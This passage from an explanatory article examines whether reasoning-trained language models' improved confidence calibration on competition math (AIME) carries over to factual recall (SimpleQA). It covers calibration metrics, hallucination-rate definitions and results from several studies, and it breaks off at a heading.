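# Whether Calibration Gains from Reasoning on Math Transfer to Factual Recall

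## Confidence, calibration and the two kinds of question

A language model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. This matters because people can't check most of what a model tells them, and a reliable confidence number next to each answer would show them which ones to check. Since 2024, AI companies have trained models to write a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. These reasoning models report their confidence more accurately than earlier models do on hard math problems, but on short factual questions the improvement is smaller, absent or reversed.

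Suppose a model works through a competition problem, gets different results by two routes, and gives its final answer at 40% confidence. The answer is wrong, but the low confidence was appropriate. Then someone asks the same model who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, in 2010. The model gives the wrong name at 95% confidence, when the right answer is Michio Sugeno. Reasoning may have made the model better at judging what it knows, and facts may just be harder. Or reasoning may only have made the model better at judging what it has just derived, in which case its confidence in a recalled fact is no more trustworthy than before.

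### How developers make a reasoning model

Training runs in stages, and any of them could change calibration. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. This produces the base model, and most of the facts it can later recall enter its weights, the network's adjustable numbers, during this stage. Instruction tuning then turns the base model into an assistant. It uses example responses and, usually, reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

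One way to make a reasoning model is distillation on traces, which is supervised training on reasoning that a stronger model wrote. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) studies two models made this way. DeepSeek trained them from Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, using 800,000 examples, of which 600,000 were long reasoning chains.

The other way is reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, write it as a function of the model's answer *y* and the reference answer *y\**:

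$$R(y, y^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ matches } y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model generates a trace and an answer, a program checks the answer, and the update makes traces that led to correct answers more likely. Math and code dominate this stage because a program can check their answers. The reward does not depend on any confidence stated in the output.

Real recipes mix these steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes supervised training on thousands of example traces, then reinforcement learning, then supervised training on both reasoning and other material, then more reinforcement learning, partly for helpfulness and harmlessness. The second supervised round used about 800,000 samples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A difference between R1 and the earlier DeepSeek-V3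 could therefore come from any of several steps. Zeng and colleagues get a cleaner comparison from DeepCoder-14B and Skywork-OR1-32B, because the developers of these models added only reinforcement learning to the two distilled models, on code for DeepCoder and on math for Skywork.

### Where the confidence number comes from

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ask for a best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. Zeng and colleagues try three variants: a percentage, a probability between 0.0 and 1.0, and a second turn in which the model rates the answer it gave in the first. Stated confidence takes little compute to collect and is available even when a company keeps a model's internals private. But the number is also generated text, and a model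 may print "95%" for reasons that have little to do with its chance of being right.

A researcher with access to the internals can use token probabilities instead. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, so one can read off how likely the words of the answer were. Damani and colleagues average over *A*, the set of positions that hold the final answer:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

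Here *x* is the question and *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is everything the model has already written, which in a reasoning model includes the trace. The trace usually settles on an answer before the final answer begins, so the model is almost certain to copy that answer whether or not it's correct. Damani and colleagues blame this for the inflated confidence they get from the method.

The last method is agreement between samples. Wei and colleagues ask each question 100 times with some randomness in the sampling, group identical answers, and use the share of the most common answer as the confidence. If 60 of 100 attempts name Sugeno, the confidence is 60%. This takes a lot of compute with reasoning models, since every attempt has its own long trace. A model can also repeat the same false name 95 times out of 100, which gives a wrong answer 95% confidence.

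Whether a model appears calibrated can depend on how its confidence is measured. Every model that Wei and colleagues tested overstated its confidence when asked for a number. But when o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, was asked the same question repeatedly, how often it gave an answer came close to that answer's accuracy.

### The level of confidence and discrimination

Confidence scores can be too high or too low overall, or they can fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard metrics treat these two failures differently.

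Expected calibration error (ECE) concerns the level. It sorts *n* answers into *M* bins of similar confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Discrimination (AUROC) concerns the order. Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

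$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{+}\,n_{-}} \sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} \Bigl( \mathbb{1}[q_i > q_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[q_i = q_j] \Bigr)$$

where *q* is the confidence and *n*<sub>+</sub> and *n*<sub>−</sub> count the right and wrong answers. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The Brier score mixes the two. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with *a* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

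$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (q_i - a_i)^2$$

The main advantage of the Brier score is that a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is *p* and the model states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term doesn't depend on *q*, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, only when *q* equals *p*.

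A small example shows how much the metrics can differ. Models A and B answer the same ten questions and get the same five right. Model A states 90% confidence on each right answer and 70% on each wrong one. Model B states 50% on every answer.

| | Confidence on 5 right answers | Confidence on 5 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
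| Model B | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Model A's answers fall into two bins of equal size. At 90% confidence its accuracy is 100%, a gap of 0.10, and at 70% confidence its accuracy is zero, a gap of 0.70. Its ECE is therefore 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.40, which is very poor. But it discriminates perfectly, because in all 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one has the higher confidence. Model B has an ECE of 0 but no discrimination.

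Most users should prefer Model A. Anyone with a record of its past answers can learn that its 70% means "wrong" and adjust, but no adjustment can extract information from Model B's constant 50%. The tie on the Brier score depends on these particular numbers, but it shows the risk of relying on one figure. Some real methods behave somewhat like Model A. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that come with supporting paragraphs, the token-probability method of Damani and colleagues had the best AUROC of all the methods they compared, 0.72, but a poor ECE of 0.36.

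Declined answers such as "I don't know" also make it harder to compare models' calibration. Zeng and colleagues compute calibration on factual questions using only the ones a model attempted, which is reasonable because a declined answer has no confidence to score. But if one model declines the questions it is least sure of and another guesses at them, their ECEs are computed on different sets of questions.

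### Math problems and factual questions

The usual math tests come from competitions. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 problems a year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right about one time in a thousand. MATH is a much larger collection of competition problems, and many researchers use a 500-problem subset called MATH-500.

AIME is a small test for measuring calibration. Zeng and colleagues run the 2024 and 2025 problems five times each, which gives 300 answers but only 60 distinct problems. If those are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin has about six. ECE estimates from so few problems are noisy, so they can show large differences but probably not small ones.

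OpenAI's SimpleQA, introduced by Wei and colleagues, is the central benchmark for factual recall, which here means giving short answers from the model's weights without search. It has 4,326 questions, such as which US television station first showed a certain Canadian reality series. Paid trainers wrote each question to have one indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time, and a second trainer had to reach the same answer independently. The trainers also saw responses from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one response was wrong, which makes the benchmark hard by design. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions have faulty reference answers or similar defects.

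A grader model sorts each response as correct, incorrect or "not attempted". A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if the model hedges it, as in "I think it was X, but I'm not sure". Wei and colleagues report the share of all questions that a model gets right and the share it gets right among those it tried, which they call "correct given attempted".

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google cleaned up SimpleQA to produce *SimpleQA Verified*. They found, for instance, 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, resolved conflicting sources, gave numerical answers an acceptable range, and dropped questions that leading models all got right, leaving 1,000 questions. Only 3.7% seem to need any reasoning, such as subtracting one date from another, and 7.3% need several steps. Nearly all the rest require no derivation,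 so the set contrasts well with AIME. Models have still improved on it, with Google DeepMind (2025) reporting 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro, against 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

TriviaQA, a 2017 collection of quiz questions, and Natural Questions, which draws on real Google searches, are older and much easier than SimpleQA. Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA because the models of the time had nearly saturated both. The two older sets are still useful as factual tests that models mostly get right, and Damani and colleagues include TriviaQA alongside SimpleQA.

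### What share of what?

Reports of factual errors usually give a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers. Benchmarks use different denominators for this rate, and the choice can reverse a ranking of models.

*KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that draws on a database of linked facts, leaves declined answers out of the denominator in its main rate, so the figure is a share of attempted answers. One can also divide by all questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a 6,000-question test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, do neither. They divide wrong answers by all responses that weren't fully correct:

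$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{declined}}$$

Haas and colleagues report enough to compute all three for two OpenAI models. The reasoning model o3 attempted 99.3% of the questions and got 51.6% of the total right. GPT-5 Mini attempted 40.4% and got 17.3% of the total right.

| Wrong answers as a share of | o3 | GPT-5 Mini |
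|---|---|---|
| attempted questions | 48.0% | 57.2% |
| all questions | 47.7% | 23.1% |
| questions not answered correctly | 98.6% | 27.9% |

o3 is the more reliable model by the first measure, but by the second it produces twice as many false answers as GPT-5 Mini. It does very badly by the third, because it almost never declined when it lacked the right answer. All three measures are valid, but they serve different purposes. The share of attempted questions is useful to someone reading an answer on the screen, and the share of all questions to someone worried about the total number of false statements. The AA-Omniscience definition comes closest to measuring whether a model recognizes its own ignorance, but it is easy to misread. Jackson and colleagues give GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, which means it answered about 49% of the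 questions wrongly, not 81%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, keeps the definition, and the lowest hallucination rate on it is now 4%, from Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Some companies don't give a denominator for their hallucination rates. OpenAI (2025) explains the rate in its o3 and o4-mini system card only as "how often the model hallucinated". For the older o1, it lists an accuracy of 0.47 and a hallucination rate of 0.16 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. These add up to 0.63, which would fit if both were shares of all questions and the model declined to answer the rest, but doesn't prove it.

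The prompt matters as much as the formula used to calculate the hallucination rate. It partly determines how often a model declines to answer, and every version of the rate changes with that. The research group Epoch AI used to give models the SimpleQA Verified questions with no further comment. Under that setup, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page. In August 2026, Epoch added a short note calling the exercise a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Across the models it retested, the average share of declined answers fell from 15% to under 1%.

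### Three meanings of transfer

An improvement transfers when a model gains it from training on one kind of question and also shows it on another kind that was not in the training. For calibration on math and facts, transfer could mean three things.

1. Ordinary reasoning training also improves calibration on facts. To test this, researchers compare an instruction-tuned model with a reasoning model from the same family, as Zeng and colleagues do. The training never rewarded accurate confidence, so any gain would be a by-product.
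2. Switching thinking on improves calibration on facts. Some models can answer either with or without a reasoning trace, so a researcher can keep the weights fixed and vary only whether the model thinks first. Any gain would then come from writing the trace.
3. Confidence trained on math carries over to facts. Damani and colleagues add a reward for accurate stated confidence, train a model on math problems, and then ask it factual questions. This could work even if ordinary reasoning training makes factual confidence worse, because here the model has practiced putting honest numbers on its answers.

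## The same models compared on competition math and on factual recall

Zeng and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether ordinary reasoning training also improves calibration on factual recall. They gave the same eight models competition math questions from AIME and factual questions from SimpleQA. Reasoning training cut calibration error on AIME by more than half in every model family. On SimpleQA, distillation increased the error at both smaller model sizes, and only the DeepSeek pair clearly improved.

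### How the comparison worked

The study compares models within three families. The first two, at 14 and 32 billion parameters, each contain an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model and a Qwen2.5 model distilled on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The 14-billion-parameter family also contains DeepCoder, and the 32-billion-parameter family also contains Skywork. The third family contains the much larger DeepSeek-V3, which is instruction-tuned, and DeepSeek-R1.

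The main prompt asked every model to reason step by step before giving its answer and confidence. The instruction-tuned models therefore wrote out some reasoning too, so the comparison is between kinds of training, not between answering with and without steps. The prompt also included a sample response with a confidence of 80%. Some models may have partly copied that number, since several of the average confidences calculated below are close to it.

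Accuracy on SimpleQA appears to be calculated over all questions, while ECE and AUROC exclude those a model declined to answer. The instruction-tuned models declined far more often, so their calibration scores cover fewer and probably easier questions.

| Model | Training | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
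| Qwen2.5-14B | instruction-tuned | 11.3% | 0.760 | 0.670 | 6.0% | 0.625 | 0.622 |
| R1-Distill-14B | distilled | 46.7% | 0.342 | 0.847 | 5.7% | 0.719 | 0.613 |
| DeepCoder-14B | distilled, then RL on code | 57.7% | 0.222 | 0.873 | 5.3% | 0.705 | 0.632 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | instruction-tuned | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 5.3% | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| R1-Distill-32B | distilled | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 7.3% | 0.702 | 0.611 |
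| Skywork-32B | distilled, then RL on math | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 6.8% | 0.624 | 0.615 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | instruction-tuned | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.798 | 21.4% | 0.515 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | mixed, with RL on reasoning | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.942 | 29.7% | 0.324 | 0.705 |

After reasoning training, the 32B model's ECE fell from 0.752 to 0.240 on math but rose from 0.623 to 0.702 on factual recall, while the ECE of DeepSeek's model fell on both. These changes alone don't show whether training made the models better or worse at judging their answers, because ECE is sensitive to accuracy, and accuracy on AIME rose by 35 to 56 points between the instruction-tuned models and their first reasoning counterparts.

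### How much of the ECE gain is just accuracy

A model that states 90% on every answer has an ECE of 0.80 if it gets 10% right and 0.20 if it gets 70% right. Its confidence has not changed at all. To see how far this explains the AIME results, let *w<sub>m</sub>* be the share of answers in bin *m*. Then:

$$\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} = \sum_m w_m\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) \le \sum_m w_m\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr| = \text{ECE}$$

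Mean confidence minus accuracy can't exceed ECE. The two are equal when the model is overconfident in every bin, because the absolute values in ECE then change nothing. On that assumption, the model's mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE.

On AIME, this gives a mean confidence of about 0.85 for Qwen2.5-32B and about 0.90 for its distilled relative. The figures are 0.80 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.82 for R1. The models' stated confidence was already high before reasoning training, which raised it only slightly but made many more of their answers correct.

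The next table splits each change in ECE into a part due to accuracy and a part due to the level of confidence. Zeng and colleagues do not report this split, which is calculated from their published tables. A minus sign means ECE improved. For facts, the table uses only the questions that every model in a family attempted, which removes the problem of declined answers. These questions come from SimpleQA and from FreshQA, a smaller factual test that includes questions with false premises.

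| Step | AIME: change in ECE | due to accuracy | due to confidence | Facts: change in ECE | due to accuracy | due to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B to R1-Distill-14B | −0.42 | −0.35 | −0.06 | +0.09 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| R1-Distill-14B to DeepCoder-14B | −0.12 | −0.11 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B to R1-Distill-32B | −0.51 | −0.56 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
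| R1-Distill-32B to Skywork-32B | −0.06 | +0.14 | −0.20 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | −0.43 | −0.45 | +0.02 | −0.18 | −0.07 | −0.11 |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

In four of the five steps, higher accuracy accounts for most or all of the improvement in ECE on AIME. The assumption that the models are overconfident in every bin looks safe for the instruction-tuned models, which got 77% to 90% of their AIME answers wrong. It is less safe for R1 and Skywork. If R1 was underconfident in some bins, its true mean confidence was below 0.82, and its confidence fell by more than the table shows. Even so, its accuracy rose by 45 points, slightly more than its ECE improved.

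Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, make the general version of this objection and cite the study by Zeng and colleagues as one that compares raw scores between models. They consider two models, A and B, that assign confidence in exactly the same way, averaging *μ*<sub>1</sub> on right answers and *μ*<sub>0</sub> on wrong ones. The models differ only in their accuracies, *a*<sub>A</sub> and *a*<sub>B</sub>. If both are overconfident in every bin, then:

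$$\text{ECE}_A - \text{ECE}_B = (a_B - a_A)(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0)$$

Suppose both models average 90% confidence on right answers and 80% on wrong ones. The last factor is then 0.9, so the rise in AIME accuracy from 23% for V3 to 68% for R1 would lower ECE by about 0.41. The actual difference in ECE was 0.43.

One of their remedies is to reweight a model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matches the other model's. Another is to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. When Yang and colleagues applied these corrections to thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, the model that had looked better calibrated often turned out to be worse calibrated. With stated confidence, the ranking reversed in as many as 60% of the comparisons in some settings. Their results show that the problem is common in practice, but not which of the comparisons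 above would reverse, because they did not test the same models as Zeng and colleagues.

### Discrimination improved on math and barely moved on SimpleQA

Reasoning training may still have changed confidence on math. R1 answers far more AIME problems correctly than V3 does at about the same mean confidence, which is possible if it gives its right answers more confidence and its wrong answers less. AUROC can measure this difference, and getting more answers right does not by itself raise a model's AUROC.

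On AIME, AUROC rose from 0.798 for V3 to 0.942 for R1. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, V3 is more confident in the wrong one about 20% of the time, and R1 about 6%. At 32B, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.813 with distillation and to 0.928 with reinforcement learning. The early figures are imprecise because Qwen2.5-32B produced only about 29 right answers in 300 attempts, possibly from as few as six distinct problems. But AUROC rose at every step in all three families, and the gains are large.

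On SimpleQA, no step changed AUROC by more than 0.02. It went from 0.695 to 0.705 for DeepSeek, and at 32B it was 0.615 both before and after reasoning training. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the improvement on math did not carry over to facts. Higher accuracy can't explain this result, and SimpleQA has enough questions that a gain like the one on AIME would have been obvious.

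The other tests in the study fill in the picture:

- On logic puzzles from LiveBench, where the question contains everything needed to find the answer, DeepSeek's AUROC rose from 0.696 to 0.908.
- On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 0.719 to 0.793.
- On SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines, it rose only from 0.645 to 0.657, although accuracy went from 39% to 60%.
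- On FreshQA it rose from 0.740 to 0.767, and at 32B from 0.732 to 0.789.

The biggest gains came on problems that a model can work out from the question alone. The models also improved on FreshQA, so reasoning training may help with facts too, though some of that gain may come from noticing false premises, which takes reasoning as well as memory.

The cleanest comparison is between R1-Distill-32B and Skywork, which differs only in its additional reinforcement learning on math. Skywork's AIME accuracy was 14 points lower despite this training, a surprising drop that Zeng and colleagues don't explain. Its ECE still improved, so higher accuracy can't explain the gain. Mean confidence fell from about 0.90 to 0.70, and AUROC rose by more than 0.11. Skywork seems to have become better at judging its math answers. On factual recall, the same training lowered confidence slightly but did not change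 discrimination.

Relative to chance, the distilled model was much better than Qwen2.5-32B at giving low confidence to its wrong answers on AIME, although its raw score was lower. The study measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve for wrong answers, which fell from 0.959 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.753 for the distilled model. Zeng and colleagues suggest that distillation may have made errors harder to spot. But random confidence scores would get a value equal to the share of answers that are wrong, and this share fell from 90% to 34%.

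The better discrimination may come from lower confidence on long traces. On the science questions, longer traces went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, most of all in R1. A long trace often means the question is hard for the model, and R1's confidence seems to reflect this. In the smaller models, ECE rose somewhat once traces passed 10,000 tokens, so their confidence did not fall far enough to match their accuracy.

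### Lower confidence on facts

R1's improvement on facts came mostly from its average confidence moving closer to its accuracy. On the questions that both models attempted, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 34.6% and ECE fell from 0.496 to 0.317. By the same calculation as before, mean confidence dropped from about 0.77 to 0.66. R1 is still overconfident, but less so than V3, which helps someone who takes the numbers at face value. AUROC changed little, however, so R1's confidence is not much better than V3's for deciding which facts to check.

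The improvement also depends on the prompt. The next table compares the main prompt with the version in which the model gives its confidence in a second turn.

| Model | AIME ECE, one turn | AIME ECE, second turn | SimpleQA ECE, one turn | SimpleQA ECE, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.752 | 0.289 | 0.623 | 0.506 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 0.240 | 0.193 | 0.702 | 0.725 |
| Skywork-32B | 0.183 | 0.076 | 0.624 | 0.656 |
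| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.570 | 0.502 | 0.515 | 0.500 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.136 | 0.167 | 0.324 | 0.551 |

When asked in a second turn, R1 was worse calibrated on SimpleQA than V3. This contradicts Zeng and colleagues' claim that the large reasoning model was consistently better calibrated on facts across prompts. The table also weakens the case that reasoning training improves calibration on math, because Qwen2.5-32B came close to the distilled model's ECE on AIME without further training, just by looking at its answer again. It presumably became much less confident in all its answers, which lowers ECE a great deal when 90% of them are wrong.

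*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows how much lower confidence alone can reduce calibration error. The researchers, from the data company Scale, noticed that o3 and o4-mini, two new reasoning models, had much lower calibration errors than older models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. They used a variant of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so big gaps count for more. As a baseline, they replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100.

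| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |

The error fell by 49 points from o1 to o3, but o3 still did not do significantly better than random numbers. It spread its confidence almost evenly over the whole range, and its accuracy was about the same at high confidence as at low. The older models did far worse than random because they stated over 90% confidence on nearly everything.

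Han and colleagues then gave the models GSM8K, a set of simple math problems. o3 got 96.7% right but stated an average confidence of only 84%, with a calibration error of 24%, while o4-mini stated 99% and had an error of 3%. So o3 was less overconfident on hard problems, but it was also underconfident on easy ones. When the researchers also asked for an explanation of the confidence score, o3's error on GSM8K fell to 9%, even though it never gave one. o3's confidence was much lower on the hard test than on the easy one, so it wasn't pure noise, but within the hard test it was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

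R1's confidence on SimpleQA distinguishes correct from incorrect answers well above chance, with an AUROC of 0.705. Still, a model's ECE on factual questions could fall either because its confidence separates correct from incorrect answers better or because its confidence is lower overall. A study has to report discrimination to show which happened.

More recent models are still very overconfident on facts. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual test in the style of SimpleQA that covers facts from many cultures, reports an ECE of 0.341 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, 0.391 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.589 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Even when they gave over 90% confidence, most of the models were right only 20% to 50% of the time. These numbers aren't comparable with those on SimpleQA, because the questions differ, but they make it unlikely that only the small models of early 2025 were overconfident.

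### The U-shaped pattern

Zeng and colleagues describe calibration on facts as U-shaped, because it improves after instruction tuning, worsens after distillation, and partly recovers with reinforcement learning. They connect this to the idea that supervised training makes models memorize while reinforcement learning helps them generalize. Distillation teaches a model to imitate confident reasoning, and reinforcement learning may teach it something more general about when its answers are right.

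The evidence for the first half of the U is decent. Distillation raised ECE on SimpleQA by 0.09 at 14B and 0.08 at 32B, and the increase persists on the questions all the models attempted. At 32B, accuracy on those questions was almost the same before and after distillation (17.4% and 17.5%), so the distilled model was more confident without being more accurate.

There is much less evidence for the recovery. DeepCoder improved on the distilled model by only 0.014, which could easily be noise. Skywork improved by 0.078 and ended up level with Qwen2.5-32B. The DeepSeek family has no distilled model in the middle, so it can't show a U. As discussed above, Skywork's recovery came from lower confidence, not better discrimination.

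The U also does not show one model changing over time, because DeepSeek trained the distilled Qwen models from the base models rather than the instruction-tuned ones. The distilled models therefore skipped the general reinforcement learning that may have made the instruction-tuned models more cautious. Zeng and colleagues checked two other distilled models whose developers started from instruction-tuned models. These also rarely declined to answer, but the check did not include ECE or AUROC, so distillation may still do less harm to confidence when it follows instruction tuning.

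The harm from distillation also appears only in fairly small models, and the two models in the one large pair differ in several training steps. The study left out code because most of the models had trouble producing both a program and a confidence score.

### Calibration on code

Reasoning training might bring similar gains on code, since developers use code as heavily as math in that training. Later studies have tested what Zeng and colleagues did not, with mixed results.

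In the closest matching experiment, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a right-or-wrong reward on either math or code and tested it on both. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* mainly proposes a new way to train confidence, and these runs are its baselines. The last column again adds accuracy and ECE, assuming overconfidence in every bin.

| Further training | Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Mean confidence (calculated) |
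|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | math | 43.9% | 0.472 | 0.644 | 0.91 |
| on math | math | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 0.91 |
| none | code | 45.5% | 0.418 | 0.690 | 0.87 |
| on code | code | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.753 | 0.76 |
| on math | code | 49.5% | 0.315 | 0.721 | 0.81 |

The math results show the same pattern as AIME, with a different model and a cleaner design. Accuracy rose by 27 points, ECE fell by the same amount, mean confidence did not change, and discrimination improved. On code, higher accuracy accounts for only about half of the drop in ECE, and lower confidence accounts for the rest. Training on math also improved calibration on code somewhat, which suggests that calibration can transfer between subjects that both involve working out an answer. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because results varied a lot between training runs. For the model trained and tested on code, the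 uncertainty in AUROC was about as large as the gain.

The gains do not seem to extend to long programming tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models try to fix problems in real software from SWE-bench Verified and asked each model after every step how likely it was to succeed. The reasoning models were about as overconfident as the others or more so, and no better at telling success from failure, although the researchers had expected them to do better. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

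Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found much the same with newer models on 100 harder tasks. After a model wrote a fix, a second copy of the model, which could not run code, inspected the fix and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average, but only 35% of its fixes worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, close to chance.

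They also told the second copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate, and split the effect roughly as this section has split the gains on AIME. GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but its confidence dropped equally on working and broken fixes, and AUROC did not improve. A simple statistical correction of its original estimates brought ECE down to 0.01 without any search for bugs. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its confidence twice as much on broken fixes as on working ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. With only 100 tasks, that difference is not statistically significant.

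Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, reach a similar conclusion for four older, non-reasoning code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tried 23 ways of estimating uncertainty on short programs, and none had an AUROC above about 0.70. Recalibrating the scores made them match the average success rate but hardly helped predict which programs would fail.

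Methods that measure agreement between programs do better. *Functional Entropy* (2026) derives confidence from whether several programs written for the same task behave alike, and its ECE is often below 0.20. Comparing behavior provides evidence about what the programs do, which a model lacks when it rates its own code from the text alone.

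## Whether the gap comes from the subject or from difficulty

Reasoning models may be poorly calibrated on SimpleQA because its questions are hard rather than because they are factual. The models that Zeng and colleagues tested got 47% to 68% of their AIME answers right but only 5% to 30% on SimpleQA, and language models, like people, are most overconfident on hard tests. Difficulty explains the gap in calibration error fairly well, because a model with similar accuracy on factual and reasoning questions usually has a similar ECE on both. It explains the gap in discrimination less well, because even at equal accuracy, models' confidence seems to separate right answers from wrong ones better on questions that need calculation than on questions that need knowledge.

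### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that people judge difficulty imperfectly. Suppose someone can't tell a hard test from an easy one and expects to score 70% on both. If they actually score 30% on the hard test and 90% on the easy one, they are overconfident by 40 points on the hard test and underconfident by 20 on the easy one, even though they are no worse at judging one subject than the other.

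Most judges can tell hard from easy to some extent, so their confidence follows accuracy partway. With mean confidence *c* and accuracy *a*, a simple version is:

$$c = \alpha + \beta a, \quad 0 \le \beta < 1 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad c - a = \alpha - (1-\beta)\,a$$

Overconfidence is largest when accuracy is low, shrinks as accuracy rises, and can turn into underconfidence.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same effect in 11 language models. They preregistered their main analyses. Five of the models were marketed as reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six, which they call chat models, included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Overall, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

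The next table averages their published results over each group of models. It leaves out a sixth question set, in which the models only rated ready-made answers.

| Question set | Reasoning: accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Chat: accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science trivia) | 97% | 91% | 0.06 | 95% | 91% | 0.07 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 97% | 84% | 0.14 | 92% | 80% | 0.16 |
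| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 85% | 93% | 0.10 | 80% | 92% | 0.12 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 75% | 86% | 0.19 | 45% | 82% | 0.40 |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 54% | 54% | 0.04 | 53% | 67% | 0.15 |

Both groups were underconfident on science trivia and overconfident on true-or-false trivia, although both sets are factual. The reasoning models had almost no advantage in ECE on either set. Their advantage on the logic puzzles was large, but they also got far more of the puzzles right.

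However, the two groups aren't cleanly separated. Gemini 2.5 Flash, classed here as a chat model, solved 97% of the logic puzzles, while the two Claude models in the reasoning group solved only 42% and 45%. Perhaps Gemini produced long reasoning and the Claude models did not.

### LifeEval

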